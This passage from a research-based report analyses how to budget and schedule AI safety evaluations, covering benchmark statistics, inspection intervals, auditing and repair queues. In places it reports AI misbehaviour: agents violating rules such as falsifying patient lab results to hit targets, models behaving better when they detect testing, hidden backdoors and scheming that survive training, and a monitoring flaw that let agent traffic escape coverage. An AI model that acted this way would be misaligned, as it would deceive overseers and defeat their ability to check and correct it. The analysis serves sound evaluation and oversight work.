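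If a model never fails in N independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because a model that failed at that rate would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing all N trials.

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, and they often aren't. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents break ethical, legal or safety rules when a performance target is hard to reach honestly. In one scenario, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial can meet its quota only by altering patients' laboratory results. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, so the rule of three puts the upper limit on its violation rate at 3.75 per cent. But the runs were two versions each of 40 scenarios. Li and colleagues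 counted scenarios instead of runs, used a stricter type of interval, and got an upper limit of 8.81 per cent.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result can change a reasonable person's mind. (Red-teaming means attacking a system deliberately to expose its failures.) The calculation compares two possibilities: that a model fails at some rate f, or at half that rate. A clean result on N prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

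[(1 − f)/(1 − f/2)]^N

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose an evaluator initially considers the two rates equally likely. A clean result on all 520 prompts reduces the probability of the higher rate from 50 to 7 per cent if f is 1 per cent, but only to 44 per cent if f is 0.1 per cent.

| Failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts reveal no failure | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
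|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 460,514 |

The number of prompts needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure, so testing for very rare failures becomes impractical. Kaur shows that if a developer can run at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean result can't halve the odds that the model has a failure with a rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for such failures and rely on other evidence.

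Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is simple and assumes the failure rates, since few published measurements exist. The exact limit also depends on the comparison, and about half as many prompts would be enough if the alternative were a model that never fails. Even with these caveats, a 520-prompt test provides little evidence about failures that occur once in 100,000 prompts. The same calculation also gives a reason not to dismiss benchmarks altogether, because a few hundred prompts without a failure are informative about common failures.

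The table also shows how search productivity depends on how often a hazard appears. A hazard that appears in a share f of independent trials has a probability of about 1 − e^(−fN) of being found in N trials. This is the hazard model's formula, with trials as the unit of effort and f in place of a, so search productivity is ten times as high for a hazard that appears once in 1,000 prompts as for one that appears once in 10,000. A real system contains both kinds, and early rounds will mostly remove the more frequent hazards.

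More skilful testing can move the limit. In Kaur's illustrative example, a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1 per cent failure rate. A high attack success rate is not enough to make a test useful, because if the campaign would also succeed against 85 per cent of acceptable models, its failure would be much weaker evidence of safety.

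To measure how often the campaign succeeds against unsafe models, evaluators need another planted-flaw test, using a model they know has the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones.

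Evaluators can sometimes reach a conclusion sooner by checking the evidence as it comes in. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi describe a sequential test that needs up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. They also find that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent used too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

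A clean result, even from a large test, applies only to the kind of prompt tested. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries represented ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks match real attacks.

### Repeating the same prompt

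AI models' replies usually vary somewhat at random, so a prompt that gets a safe reply once may get an unsafe one the next time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) measured this with 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. Four models answered each prompt three times, as in an ordinary benchmark, and then up to 100 times.

On the ordinary test, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989, where 1 is perfect. Across 100 replies per prompt, Gemma failed 19.5 per cent of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8 per cent. Broadwater concludes that shallow tests can miss large differences in reliability.

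But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because a larger sample makes an average more precise without pushing it up or down. The ordinary test gives half marks when a model neither clearly refuses nor does harm. On that scale, the repeated replies would score about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. Something else probably differed between the two sets of results.

The case for repetition is stronger when evaluators want to know whether a particular prompt is safe. If a prompt causes a failure 5 per cent of the time, three replies have an 86 per cent chance of missing it, while 100 replies have less than a 1 per cent chance. For all four models, fewer prompts had no recorded failures after repetition. Repetition is also cheap. Broadwater estimates that going from three replies to 50 on a set of 225 prompts raises the cost from $0.06 to $0.95 per model.

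The estimates stabilized after 20 to 50 replies per prompt, so further repetition adds little. It also doesn't widen the search, because 9,000 replies to 90 prompts still test only those 90 prompts. Adding similar prompts has the same problem to a lesser extent. Kaur calculates that if prompts come in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between results within each family, 520 prompts provide only about as much information as 150 independent ones.

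### Counting new hazards

The number of hazards evaluators find in a round is a poor guide to inflow, because it rises with effort and includes leftovers from earlier rounds. A developer that keeps old versions of its system can separate new hazards from leftovers by checking whether the previous round's version already had each hazard found. If evaluators find ten hazards, five of them new, and the detection probability is 50 per cent, the inflow is about 5/0.5, or ten.

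Developers budgeting for a future model have little evidence that it will have fewer hazards than the last one. Li and colleagues ran their 40 scenarios on earlier and later models from nine product families. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four, but only two of the changes were too large to attribute to chance, and both were increases. The rate rose from 40.0 to 62.8 per cent between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, and from 6.3 to 21.2 per cent between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. However, violations became clearly less severe in three of the other families, which would lower the harm rate.

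One flaw could cause violations in several scenarios, so the violation rate is not a count of hazards. The scenarios are also artificial, and AI models scored the results. But a developer could use the same design to estimate the inflow of new hazards. Suppose the old model fails 12 scenarios and the new one fails ten, including seven that the old model also failed. The other three failures suggest new hazards, and the seven shared failures suggest that 58 per cent of the old hazards survived the change of model. Each model should attempt every scenario several times, or random variation will look like hazards appearing and disappearing.

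A model's size may also matter. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reports what it describes as the first preregistered measurements of how the work of making models safe grows with their size. (Preregistered means that the analysis plan was public before the results were known.) The paper measures the effort needed to reduce a given problem to a fixed level rather than the number of failures, so it bears more directly on the cost of removing hazards than on inflow. It assumes that effort is proportional to N^α, where N is the model's size.

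For resistance to adversarial attacks in a family of text classifiers, α was 0.60, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much computing. A second study, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, found an α of −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for risky attitudes the models expressed. In all three cases, effort grew more slowly than model size. The result for flattery and excessive agreement was inconclusive.

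These figures are reassuring for a developer whose safety budget grows with its models, but they come from one training method for each problem. The effort also grew faster towards the top of the size range, and Canale makes no claim about the most advanced models. A developer would be unwise to extrapolate a lower inflow from these figures.

### Lapse and harm rates

There seem to be no published lapse rates for AI hazards. A developer can make a rough estimate from its retirement schedule and the share of old flaws that reappear in new models, using tests like the one above. It should check that ordinary safety training removes hazards before counting it as a cause of lapse. Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Training removed the backdoor quickly when the trigger was known, but otherwise it survived safety training at four of the five model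 sizes.

The ages of newly found hazards provide a check on the miss rate estimated from planted-flaw tests. In the running example, 47 per cent of the hazards present before each settled round arrived since the last one, so about 47 per cent of finds should be new. If a developer finds that only 20 per cent are new, the other 80 per cent of the stock are hazards that earlier rounds missed. At a lapse rate of 5 per cent, this would mean that each round misses about 84 per cent of hazards, regardless of the planted-flaw results. The calculation assumes that old and new hazards are equally easy to find. If the old ones are harder to find, the true miss rate is higher.

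*Comprehension Audits* describes proposals by Chan and colleagues that would supply much of this information. Under these proposals, developers would record the rate of defects and the time taken to discover them, grouped by severity. These records arrive late because nobody can log a hazard's age before finding it.

The harm rate is probably the most uncertain input. Evaluators can estimate how many times a model will fail by multiplying its failure rate by expected use, but the result depends heavily on what counts as a failure. For 100,000 queries like those in the test, Broadwater's figures imply about 7,800 failures by GPT-OSS if gibberish and unclear refusals count, and about 1,300 if only harmful replies do. Either count would still have to be converted into money, which is difficult because most harmful replies probably cause no damage, while a few could cause a great deal.

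A developer can work with a range of harm rates by using the ordinary average, because total harm is proportional to the harm rate. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be $4,000 or $400,000 a quarter. The average is $202,000, which gives a carry-over budget of $1.30 million a quarter. Using $40,000, which is ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the higher one, would give only $0.58 million. Leaving out unlikely disasters because they are hard to price also lowers the average and makes the budget too small.

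### Blind spots

All the calculations so far assume that more searching finds more hazards, but a method cannot find hazards in its blind spot however much it is used. Suppose 10 per cent of new hazards in the running example fall there. One such hazard then arrives each quarter, and at a lapse rate of 5 per cent their number levels off at 20. Together they do $0.8 million of harm a quarter, which a larger budget for the same method would not reduce.

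Invisible hazards would build up slowly, to about four after a year and nine after three years, so a programme could look successful for a long time. Capture–recapture would not reveal the build-up if both teams had the same blind spot, and planted flaws would reveal it only if some of them belonged to the invisible class.

Canale distinguishes between the safety a developer observes, the safety a further audit measures and the true level of safety. If developers fix every failure they see, observed safety can stay at 100 per cent while hidden failures accumulate. An audit with no false alarms may find some of these failures, but the level of safety it measures will always equal or exceed the true level.

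A possible blind spot also limits what a run of clean results can prove. The developer in the earlier example gives a hazard a 20 per cent chance of being present. If there is an even chance that the method can't detect this hazard at all, no number of clean rounds will bring that probability below 11 per cent.

Evaluations may miss hazards if AI models recognise tests and behave better in them than in real use. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier studies in which leading models showed some awareness of being evaluated and behaved differently as a result. Their own exercise shows that specialists can fail to identify models that hide their abilities. However, researchers had trained those models to hide them, and such models may be harder to detect than ones that come to do so by accident. Neither the earlier studies nor the exercise shows what share of real hazards evaluations miss for this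 reason. Kaur notes that if a model behaves differently under test, a detection probability measured on a more cooperative reference model will be too high.

Adding a method that fails in different ways can catch hazards the first method misses, such as reviewing records of real use alongside staged tests. In AuditBench, for example, some models gave only positive feedback to users who said they worked for Anthropic. The investigating agent rarely discovered this through conversation, and none of the tools that examined the models' internal workings helped. Another tool revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models.

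In the running example, suppose a second method could find the invisible hazards at the same price and productivity as the first. Clearing the backlog of 20 would take an initial round of about $1.4 million. After that, spending $0.15 million a quarter would keep the number of these hazards just below five after each round and save about $0.46 million a quarter, counting both search costs and harm. The developer can't know in advance that the blind spot exists, but if it thought the chance was 50%, the expected saving would still justify a trial.

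### Which input moves the budget most

The table shows the settled carry-over budget in the running example when one input changes and the others keep their invented values. Budgets are in millions of dollars per quarter, and the original is $0.58 million.

| Input | One tenth | Half | Double | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, $40,000 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 1.75 |
| Inflow, 10 a quarter | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 1.75 |
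| Effort price, $1 million | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 1.49 |
| Search productivity, 1 | 1.49 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Lapse rate, 5% | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.17 |

The harm rate and inflow have the largest effects, which are identical because doubling the number of hazards justifies as much extra searching as doubling the harm from each. In practice the harm rate will usually matter more, because estimates of it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, whereas a developer can narrow down inflow by examining old versions of its system. The lapse rate hardly matters unless it is well above 10 per cent, so a developer whose hazards mostly persist needn't spend much on measuring it.

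A developer that learns its evaluators are half as productive as it thought should spend more, because each hazard takes more effort to remove and the reduction in harm is still worth paying for. The best budget starts to fall only when searching becomes extremely unproductive.

If the true harm rate is half or double the estimate, a budget based on the estimate raises the total cost of searching and harm by only 7 or 8 per cent. Larger errors cost more, and underestimates are worse than overestimates. A developer that assumes a harm rate of $40,000 when the true rate is $400,000 loses about $2.8 million a quarter compared with the best budget. If the true rate is $4,000, it loses about $0.3 million.

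A blind spot barely changes the budget that this kind of analysis recommends, even when it greatly increases harm. If the existing method cannot detect 10 per cent of new hazards, the best budget for it falls slightly, from $0.58 million to $0.55 million, because there are fewer hazards for it to find. But harm rises from $0.48 million to $1.26 million a quarter.

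## Choosing how often to evaluate

In the running example, the developer evaluates every quarter and decides only how hard to search. In practice, it also has to decide how often to evaluate. In the hazard model, two half-sized searches find as much as one full-sized search, so if rounds had no fixed cost, the developer could split its effort into ever smaller and more frequent searches. Real rounds have fixed costs that make it worthwhile to wait. However small the search, engineers have to prepare a test environment, evaluators have to learn how the system has changed, and managers have to read the report and act on it.

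### The best interval

Suppose each round has a fixed cost K, and hazards arrive at a steady rate of λ a year. Each hazard does D of harm a year until evaluators find it, and none lapse. Rounds are T years apart. If every round finds every hazard, a new hazard goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, so the yearly cost of rounds and harm is

K/T + λDT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

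T = √(2K/(λD))

In the running example, λ is 40 a year and D is $160,000 a year. If K is $1 million, an invented figure, the best interval between evaluations is 6.7 months.

Now suppose each round finds a given hazard with probability q, however many rounds have already missed it. Finding the hazard takes 1/q rounds on average. The first comes after half an interval and each later one after another full interval, so the hazard lasts T(1/q − 1/2) years. Putting this in place of T/2 gives

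T = √(K/(λD(1/q − 1/2)))

At q = 0.5, the best interval falls to 3.9 months.

The reasoning comes from reliability engineering, where Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan did much to establish the classic inspection models in the 1960s. Those models cover equipment whose failures go unnoticed until someone checks it.

The table gives the yearly cost for some convenient intervals. These totals include the harm a new hazard does before its first round, which earlier sections left out because extra effort cannot reduce it.

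| Interval | Every hazard found | Half found each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $12.3 million | $12.8 million |
| 3 months | $4.8 million | $6.4 million |
| 6 months | $3.6 million | $6.8 million |
| 12 months | $4.2 million | $10.6 million |

Total cost changes little near the best interval, so rough estimates of the inputs are good enough. An interval 50 per cent too long raises the total by only 8 per cent. The best interval varies with the inverse square root of the harm rate, so the rate has to quadruple to halve the interval. Ignoring lapse also matters little here, since including it at 5 per cent a quarter lengthens the two intervals only to 7.0 and 4.3 months.

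### Weak tests and repeated misses

The shorter interval for a weaker test assumes that every round gives a missed hazard a fresh chance of discovery. Suppose instead that the method always finds the same half of the hazards and never finds the other half. Another round then helps only with the findable ones, and the best interval is

T = √(2K/(qλD))

or 9.5 months. The same 50 per cent detection rate can therefore justify a round every four months or one every nine or ten, depending on why the test misses things. Hazards in the method's blind spot pile up on either schedule.

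A developer can check which case is closer by running a second round on an unchanged system. If the first round found ten hazards and each miss is independent, the second should find about five. If it finds none, a different method would probably help more than extra rounds.

### Inspecting Manhattan's manholes

*Reactive Point Processes* (Ertekin, Rudin and McCormick, 2015) applies this kind of calculation to about 53,500 manholes that give access to Manhattan's underground power cables. The manholes occasionally smoke, catch fire or explode. At the time, the state required the power company, Con Edison, to inspect each one at least every five years.

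Ertekin and colleagues fitted a model to past events and simulated the next 20 years with inspection intervals of one to 20 years. They estimated that inspecting every four years instead of every six would prevent about 100 events a year. The shorter interval needs about 4,500 more inspections a year, or 45 for each event prevented, so it is worthwhile if the average event costs more than 45 inspections. The paper gives a formula for choosing the interval but doesn't specify the cost of an event or an inspection.

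The records of past events were real, but the inspection programme was too new for anyone to measure its full effect, so Ertekin and colleagues worked with experts to choose an effect for the simulation. They assumed that half of all inspections lead to a repair, and that the benefit of an urgent repair fades over about eight years. The figure of 100 events depends on those assumptions. Ertekin and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which a second inspection reduced a manhole's risk by less than the first, which is a reason not to assume that every extra round brings the same benefit.

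### Calendars, triggers and continuous checks

The formulas assume that hazards arrive steadily, but AI hazards may arrive in batches when a developer changes its model. Suppose all ten hazards in a quarter arrive with a new version, and each evaluation round finds every hazard present. Running a round right after every second version costs $2.8 million a year, including harm. Running it just before every second version instead costs $4.4 million a year, or $1.6 million more, because each batch then stays in the system for three or six months.

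Triggers work only if somebody notices the change. The interview agent described earlier changed even between logged updates, so a developer that evaluates after model changes still needs a deadline for the next evaluation, even if it notices no change.

An incident is another sensible trigger for an evaluation. In Ertekin and colleagues' fitted curve, one manhole event raises the risk of another, and the added risk halves in about four weeks. We don't know whether AI incidents cluster in the same way, but if they do, the evaluation has to follow quickly.

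*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares schedules for internal auditors, who examine a company's controls and report to its board. In most industries, internal auditors review high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues consider annual audits suitable for governance, such as who can approve a release, because governance changes slowly. Findings about a model go out of date much faster.

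Quarterly audits of the same area are rare even in high-risk industries, because each one can take weeks of interviews and paperwork and distracts staff from safety work. Gomez and colleagues would reserve them for the highest-risk areas and for the period after a serious incident. They also recommend unscheduled reviews, which can give limited assurance within six to eight weeks. Even these reviews take much longer than some incidents, such as the intrusion into Hugging Face, which lasted three days.

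Continuous auditing uses software to check logs and access controls constantly. This makes each check much cheaper, and in the formula a hundredfold cut in K would shorten the interval from 3.9 months to 12 days. But the software is expensive to build, needs its own oversight, and may miss the same hazard every day. It also achieves nothing if staff let a run continue after an alert, as happened at OpenAI in June.

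### What frameworks and laws require

Many developers have published safety frameworks without committing to an evaluation schedule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 frameworks, and seven got 10 per cent or less for evaluation frequency. Naver, a South Korean technology company, scored 90 per cent for promising an evaluation every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Anthropic scored 100 per cent for specifying both a time interval and an increase in computing power. That score seems to refer to Anthropic's policy before it was rewritten in February 2026, so it is not evidence of the current terms.

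The commitments to outside evaluation are even looser, and set conditions rather than dates. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes three frameworks, in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible".

Some laws are more specific. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its safety requirements. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models.

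None of these provisions sets how often a search for hazards must be done. An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has met its obligations rather than looking for flaws in its systems. California's deadline applies to the reporting of assessments. California can also fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation. It would be hard to penalise a developer for waiting too long between evaluations if its framework sets no interval.

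If yearly audits became the only searches, the delay could be expensive. In the running example with q at 0.5, yearly rounds cost 71 per cent more than rounds at the best interval.

### Late detection of dangerous capabilities

Evaluators also want to know when a model first becomes capable of something dangerous. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, simulate how late the answer may come. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5, and assume that new systems become one point more dangerous in each time step. The chance that testing has missed the crossing is

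e^(−R)

where R is the combined sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the system's current level. This is the hazard model's miss probability, with test sensitivity in place of effort.

| Tests | Average lag, if detected | Chance of never detecting the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive at every level | 0.5 steps | Almost zero |
| A quarter as sensitive | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% |
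| Sensitive up to level 6, weak above it | Just under 0.5 steps | About 10% |
| A quarter as sensitive up to level 6, weak above it | 1.27 steps | 40% |

An average lag can mislead. The lag in the last row looks better than the one in the second row only because it leaves out the 40 per cent of cases in which nobody ever detects the crossing. Evaluators who ran out of money for harder tests could end up in the situation the last row describes. If the threshold lies beyond the range of the good tests, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80 per cent.

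All of these values are illustrative. A step measures progress in AI, not months, so if progress sped up, evaluators would have to test more often to keep the lag equally short in terms of capability. Bova and colleagues also assume that repeating an old test gives the old result. Under that assumption, more frequent rounds help only if evaluators have tests ready for the levels of danger that models have newly reached. Bova and colleagues advise dividing investment between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

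*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) applied this approach to data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR does this by fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths. In the simulations, continuing with current practice under a limited budget led to substantial lags. Bova recommends using METR's method more widely where it suits the risk, because it reduces the lag.

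### Predictable or random timing

Regular rounds are best for hazards that don't change in response to the schedule, such as software flaws. If rounds came at completely random times but still averaged 6.7 months apart, the average time between a hazard's appearance and the next round would rise from 3.4 to 6.7 months, because more hazards would appear during the long gaps. In the running example with perfect detection, harm would double from $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year. Random timing is worth this extra harm only if the inspected party would otherwise exploit the schedule.

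*Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) analyzes when inspections should be predictable. In its model, a principal hires an agent for a long project and wants the cheapest series of inspections that keeps the agent working. The project ends in a breakthrough, which work makes more likely, or a breakdown, which work prevents. The principal commits to an inspection policy in advance and ends the project if an inspection reveals shirking.

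If inspections always reveal past shirking, regular inspections are cheapest when work mainly brings breakthroughs closer, and random ones are cheapest when it mainly prevents breakdowns. This is because an inspection can lead to punishment only if the project is still running. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shirking leads to breakdowns at a rate of one a year. An inspection after exactly 12 months has a 37 per cent chance of arriving before a breakdown. If the inspection instead comes after either six or 18 months, with equal probability, the chance is 41 per cent, because coming six months early raises the chance more than coming six months late lowers it. When work mainly produces breakthroughs, shirking makes the project last longer, and regular inspections become cheaper.

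Imperfect inspections change the result because shirking may leave no evidence at first, so a second inspection soon after a clean one is mostly wasted. If inspections are poor enough at detecting shirking, regular ones are cheapest even for preventing breakdowns. If they are better, the cheapest policy leaves a period without inspections after each one. The next inspection may come exactly when that period ends, and otherwise comes at a random time afterward.

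A regulator that wants a developer to keep its safeguards running is probably closer to the breakdown case. That favours some randomness in the timing of inspections, but only if an inspection is likely to reveal a lapse. Ball and Knoepfle's main model also assumes that evidence of shirking never disappears, so it doesn't cover a developer that could switch its safeguards back on the day before an announced visit and leave no record. They cite earlier work by Lazear in which inspections reveal only current conduct, and the cheapest policy is to spread inspections evenly at random.

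Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a firm that reports a safety or fairness figure in each of 12 rounds and an auditor who checks some of the reports. The table below gives the average number of rounds before the auditor notices an overstatement of five percentage points.

| Firm's conduct | Every third round, known | Four random rounds, known | Four random rounds, secret |
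|---|---|---|---|
| Misreports in every round | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Misreports when it expects no audit | Never | Never | 2.1 |

Choosing audit dates at random does not help if the firm knows them, because the auditor then sees only honest reports. When the firm has to guess the dates, the auditor catches it in all 30 simulated runs.

More frequent or secret audits may still fail if the firm controls the evidence. In another set of runs, the firm reduced the sample behind its report from 1,000 cases to 100. For a reported figure of 50 per cent, this widens the auditor's margin of error from about three percentage points to ten, so the auditor cannot distinguish a five-point misstatement from chance. Burnat and Davidson prove that such a firm can escape detection even if the auditor checks every round. Requiring a minimum sample size exposed the firm after two rounds, though the same rule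 would flag an honest firm with few cases. The benchmark's data are synthetic, and because it has no payoffs, it cannot be used to predict which strategy a real firm would choose.

A regulator can get much of the benefit of surprise by choosing a secret date within each fixed period. In the running example, this raises harm by only a sixth, while completely random timing doubles it. But a developer inspected early in a period knows it won't be inspected again until the next one begins.

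Long gaps can also weaken deterrence. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a firm that does not know whether its inspector is able to carry out many audits. Each period without an audit makes the firm think it more likely that the inspector lacks capacity. Suppose a capable inspector audits in half of all quarters and a constrained one in a tenth, and the firm initially considers the two equally likely. After four quarters without an audit, the firm should put the chance that the inspector is constrained at 91 per cent. It should then expect a 13 per cent chance of an audit in the next quarter, down from 30 per cent at the start.

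Lukyanov proves that, under certain conditions, every firm that weighs the odds will eventually break the rules if it goes long enough without an audit, even while a capable inspector is trying as hard as possible. This may take a very long time if the firm is patient, and a clean audit can restore deterrence. Still, the result gives a regulator that keeps audit dates secret a reason to guarantee a minimum number of audits.

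### When embedded evaluators are worth their cost

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Because they are present continuously, the developer has fewer unobserved periods to exploit. Each round also costs much less to set up, because the evaluators already know the systems and have the necessary agreements in place.

Two pilots have tested the idea. In one, in March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The exercise revealed several previously unknown vulnerabilities, including a single setting that could be changed to relabel an agent's traffic so that the monitor no longer covered it. METR considered this flaw very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure, so more rounds of remote testing would probably have missed it.

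The second pilot followed the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved. Working on site did not alone give them the evidence they needed, because they could not query the model involved and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

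Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and extra investigations after serious incidents. Until that is feasible, they would accept periodic visits. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to substantially outweigh the costs, but this is a judgement, and they don't estimate either in dollars.

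In the interval model, such a judgement depends on how long hazards would last with the team in place and how much harm they do. With q at 0.5 and rounds at the best interval, a hazard lasts 5.8 months on average, and rounds and harm together cost $6.2 million a year. An embedded team that replaced the rounds at $4 million a year would pay for itself if it brought the average life of a hazard below 4.1 months. If each hazard did a tenth as much harm, rounds and harm would together cost only $2 million a year, so the team could not pay for itself however quickly it worked. At ten times the original harm, the developer would need a round every five weeks. The rounds alone would cost nearly $10 million a year, and the team would be much easier to justify.

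A team of embedded evaluators may be worth having at a lower harm rate if it can find hazards that the evaluation rounds cannot. In the earlier example, hazards in the blind spot eventually caused $3.2 million of harm a year. The team could reduce that harm only if the hazards depended on things it can see from inside, such as permissions, monitoring and training.

Evaluating models during training is promising because a test of the finished model may come too late. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model's output stated that it was being tested rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent during one stage of training. They also describe how signs of scheming can appear during training and then stop being visible. An evaluator who sees only the final version would have no record of the change.

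Remote access is usually enough for a standard capability test of a finished model. Few organisations can supply embedded evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues expect embedding evaluators to take staff away from research and pre-release tests. A small team is therefore best used on internal systems that change often and could do serious harm, at a developer that will open its logs and fix what the team finds.

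## Dividing the money between finding and fixing

So far, an evaluation round has removed every hazard it found, as if finding and fixing were a single step. In practice, a hazard goes on doing harm after evaluators report it, until engineers fix it. Each settled round in the running example finds about 9.4 hazards. If engineers can fix only six a quarter, the first round leaves 3.4 known hazards unfixed. Even if known hazards lapse at the same 5 per cent as hidden ones, the list grows to about 12.6 within a year, more than the 11.9 that nobody has found. (The repair costs and capacities in these calculations are invented, like the rest of the example.)

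### The repair backlog

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, whose pool of hidden software weaknesses resembles the stock of hazards, adds a queue for repairs. The model follows a latent pool of weaknesses that nobody has found, the discoveries that drain it, and a backlog of valid discoveries that nobody has fixed:

change in pool = new weaknesses − discoveries − accidental removals

change in backlog = valid discoveries − repairs

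The backlog stays under control only if engineers can fix weaknesses faster than valid discoveries arrive, on average over a long period. For example, a team that can fix 12 weaknesses a quarter and receives eight valid reports can cope with a new AI tool only if the tool speeds up discovery by less than 50%.

That limit applies while the pool stays about the same size. Faster discovery drains the pool, so a surge of reports may be temporary. Suppose the developer in the running example inherits 200 hazards and finds 188 of them in its first round. A team that fixes 12 a quarter could keep up with the 9.4 found each quarter after that, but it would need about seven years to clear the initial surge, so hiring temporary engineers would make more sense than permanently enlarging the team.

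If ten hazards arrive each quarter and engineers fix only six, the total levels off only when the other four lapse each quarter. At a lapse rate of 5 per cent, that happens when known and unknown hazards together number 80. The total is the same whether the search budget is $0.58 million a quarter, which leaves 12 hazards hidden and 68 known but unfixed, or $0.07 million, which finds just six a quarter and leaves all 80 hidden. If a known hazard does as much harm as a hidden one, harm is $3.2 million a quarter either way. One more fix a quarter would eventually reduce the total by 20 hazards and save $0.8 million a quarter, so the next dollar should go to repair.

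The longer list has some value because engineers can choose the six worst hazards, and staff can restrict a faulty tool while it waits for a fix. But overload makes it harder to choose well. In the vulnerability model, triage (sorting reports by urgency) gets worse once there are more reports than the staff can handle, and dangerous weaknesses wait behind trivial ones.

The paper also simulates 260 linked systems. When a few of them were highly connected and discovery ran at eight times its usual speed, doubling repair capacity left a damage score of 0.66, weakening the links by 60 per cent left 0.83, and doing both left 0.62. The reported results do not support the paper's claim that weakening the links can limit damage more than faster repair does. The inputs are synthetic, so the figures don't show how large the effect would be in a real company.

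### What real repair queues look like

Overload seems to be common in software repair. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (Stucke, 2026) examined public records from the Apache and Mozilla software projects and found that 94 to 100 per cent of new items joined queues where work arrived at least as fast as people completed it. Most of these items were probably ordinary bugs, and volunteers maintain many Apache projects, so an AI developer's queues may differ.

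Priority labels had little influence on how quickly engineers at Apache resolved items, and predicted it no better than a coin toss. In a replay of the records, handling the most severe items first cut the average wait for critical items by an estimated 227 days at Apache and 59 days at Mozilla, with no extra capacity. The replay assumes that engineers can switch freely between their team's items.

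Reserving some engineers for critical work could also help, but a reservation that is too small may be worse than none. Critical items at Apache took 265 days on average, although half took 17 days or less. Stucke estimates the average under different reservations:

| Capacity reserved for critical items | Estimated average time to resolve |
|---|---|
| 19.7% | 640 days |
| 25.4% | 137.5 days |
| 35.5% | 46.7 days |

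At 19.7 per cent, the reserved engineers are busy 90 per cent of the time, so a few long jobs hold up everything behind them. Reserving engineers would also delay less urgent work, and nobody has tried it.

Spare capacity also has to belong to people with the right expertise. At Qt, another software project, teams using up to a quarter of their own capacity could handle only 13 per cent of critical items, but they could handle 98 per cent if teams with overlapping expertise helped one another. At MariaDB, the figure stayed at 14 per cent even with this arrangement because the potential helpers had no spare time. An AI developer could have a similar problem if its backlog consists of model behaviours and its spare engineers know only about network permissions.

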